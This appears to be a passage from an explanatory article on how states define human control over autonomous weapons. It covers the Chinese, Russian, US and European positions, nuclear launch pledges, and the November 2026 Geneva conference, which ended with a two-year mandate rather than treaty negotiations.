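China has also used a narrow definition. Its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of the weapons at issue: they are lethal, they work with no human control at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of circumstances, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army would have little use for a weapon with all five features, and adding a working off switch would exclude it from the definition.

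In 2022 China told the talks that acceptable autonomous weapons are those that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American directive, because it would exclude a homing missile that nobody can recall. China's diplomats have not shown how its own forces apply the idea, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese weapons can do.

Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each government should decide how to keep control of its weapons. This leaves no specific rule for judging a drone like the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia. The attack may still have been unlawful, because a government that rejects new rules remains bound by the duty of distinction.

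### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to require human approval concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either commitment.

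The 2022 pledge is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it also covers "informing" the decision. If an automatic warning system reports a false attack and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision. Stanislav Petrov worked at the earlier, informing stage, where someone could still doubt the warning. Both pledges are political commitments without inspections, but leaders have a strong motive to keep them because no president wants a machine or a junior officer to start a nuclear war.

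The table sorts the policies by what they demand.

| Policy or position | Approval before an attack | Power to stop an attack | Judgment at an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive: semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects the target or group | Not always | Yes |
| US directive: operator-supervised weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| US directive: other autonomous weapons | No | A way to deactivate functions, with no time limit | Yes, usually with senior review |
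| Germany | Humans decide over life and death | Depends on the weapon and context | Yes |
| France and Britain | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Yes |
| China's 2022 paper | No general rule | Yes, at any time | Yes |
| Russia | Left to each government | Left to each government | Left to each government |
| Nuclear pledge of 2022 | Yes | Not specified | Yes, in the information behind the decision |

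### The draft before the Geneva conference

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the countries that joined it. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In March 2026 its draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and several delegations wanted this to apply from a weapon's design to its use. The Lieber Institute counts more than 70 countries that supported a binding standard in these or similar words. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

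The difference matters when an operator is locked out. An operator can act carefully and in good faith but be unable to affect what the weapon does, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably did. The word "control" at least raises the question of whether the operator could have changed the result. But "context-appropriate" weakens it, since a government could claim that it is appropriate for the operator to have no power to intervene in a fast attack.

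The United States gave three reasons for its position: humanitarian law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution; a fixed standard could put armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it; and commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. The second is the most practical, but it applies equally to any limit an enemy might break, including limits the United States has accepted on other weapons.

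The experts later agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that called for negotiations. The vote showed that most governments support negotiations, but the Geneva talks still require consensus.

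### The conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign to negotiate a binding treaty in one year. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

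Bot Mutiny attributes the failure of the treaty mandate to Russian objections during the last night. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* adds that some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The United States also opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Head Topics names Israel as a third opponent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the problem as a balance between countries that have the power and countries that have the majority.

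The parties adopted a compromise that gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the work to establish which weapons the law already forbids and which it only needs to regulate. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, so the final document may not be binding.

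Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Her optimism has some basis, because the parties have agreed for the first time in more than ten years of discussion to draw up an instrument.

The Red Cross was more critical. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, Anews reports. It urged governments to act on the October vote and repeated its call for the prohibitions and limits it proposed in 2021. Its complaint about the mandate is fair, because the countries that refused to promise a treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028, when the experts' recommendation is due, and by then their armies will probably have many more of these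 weapons.
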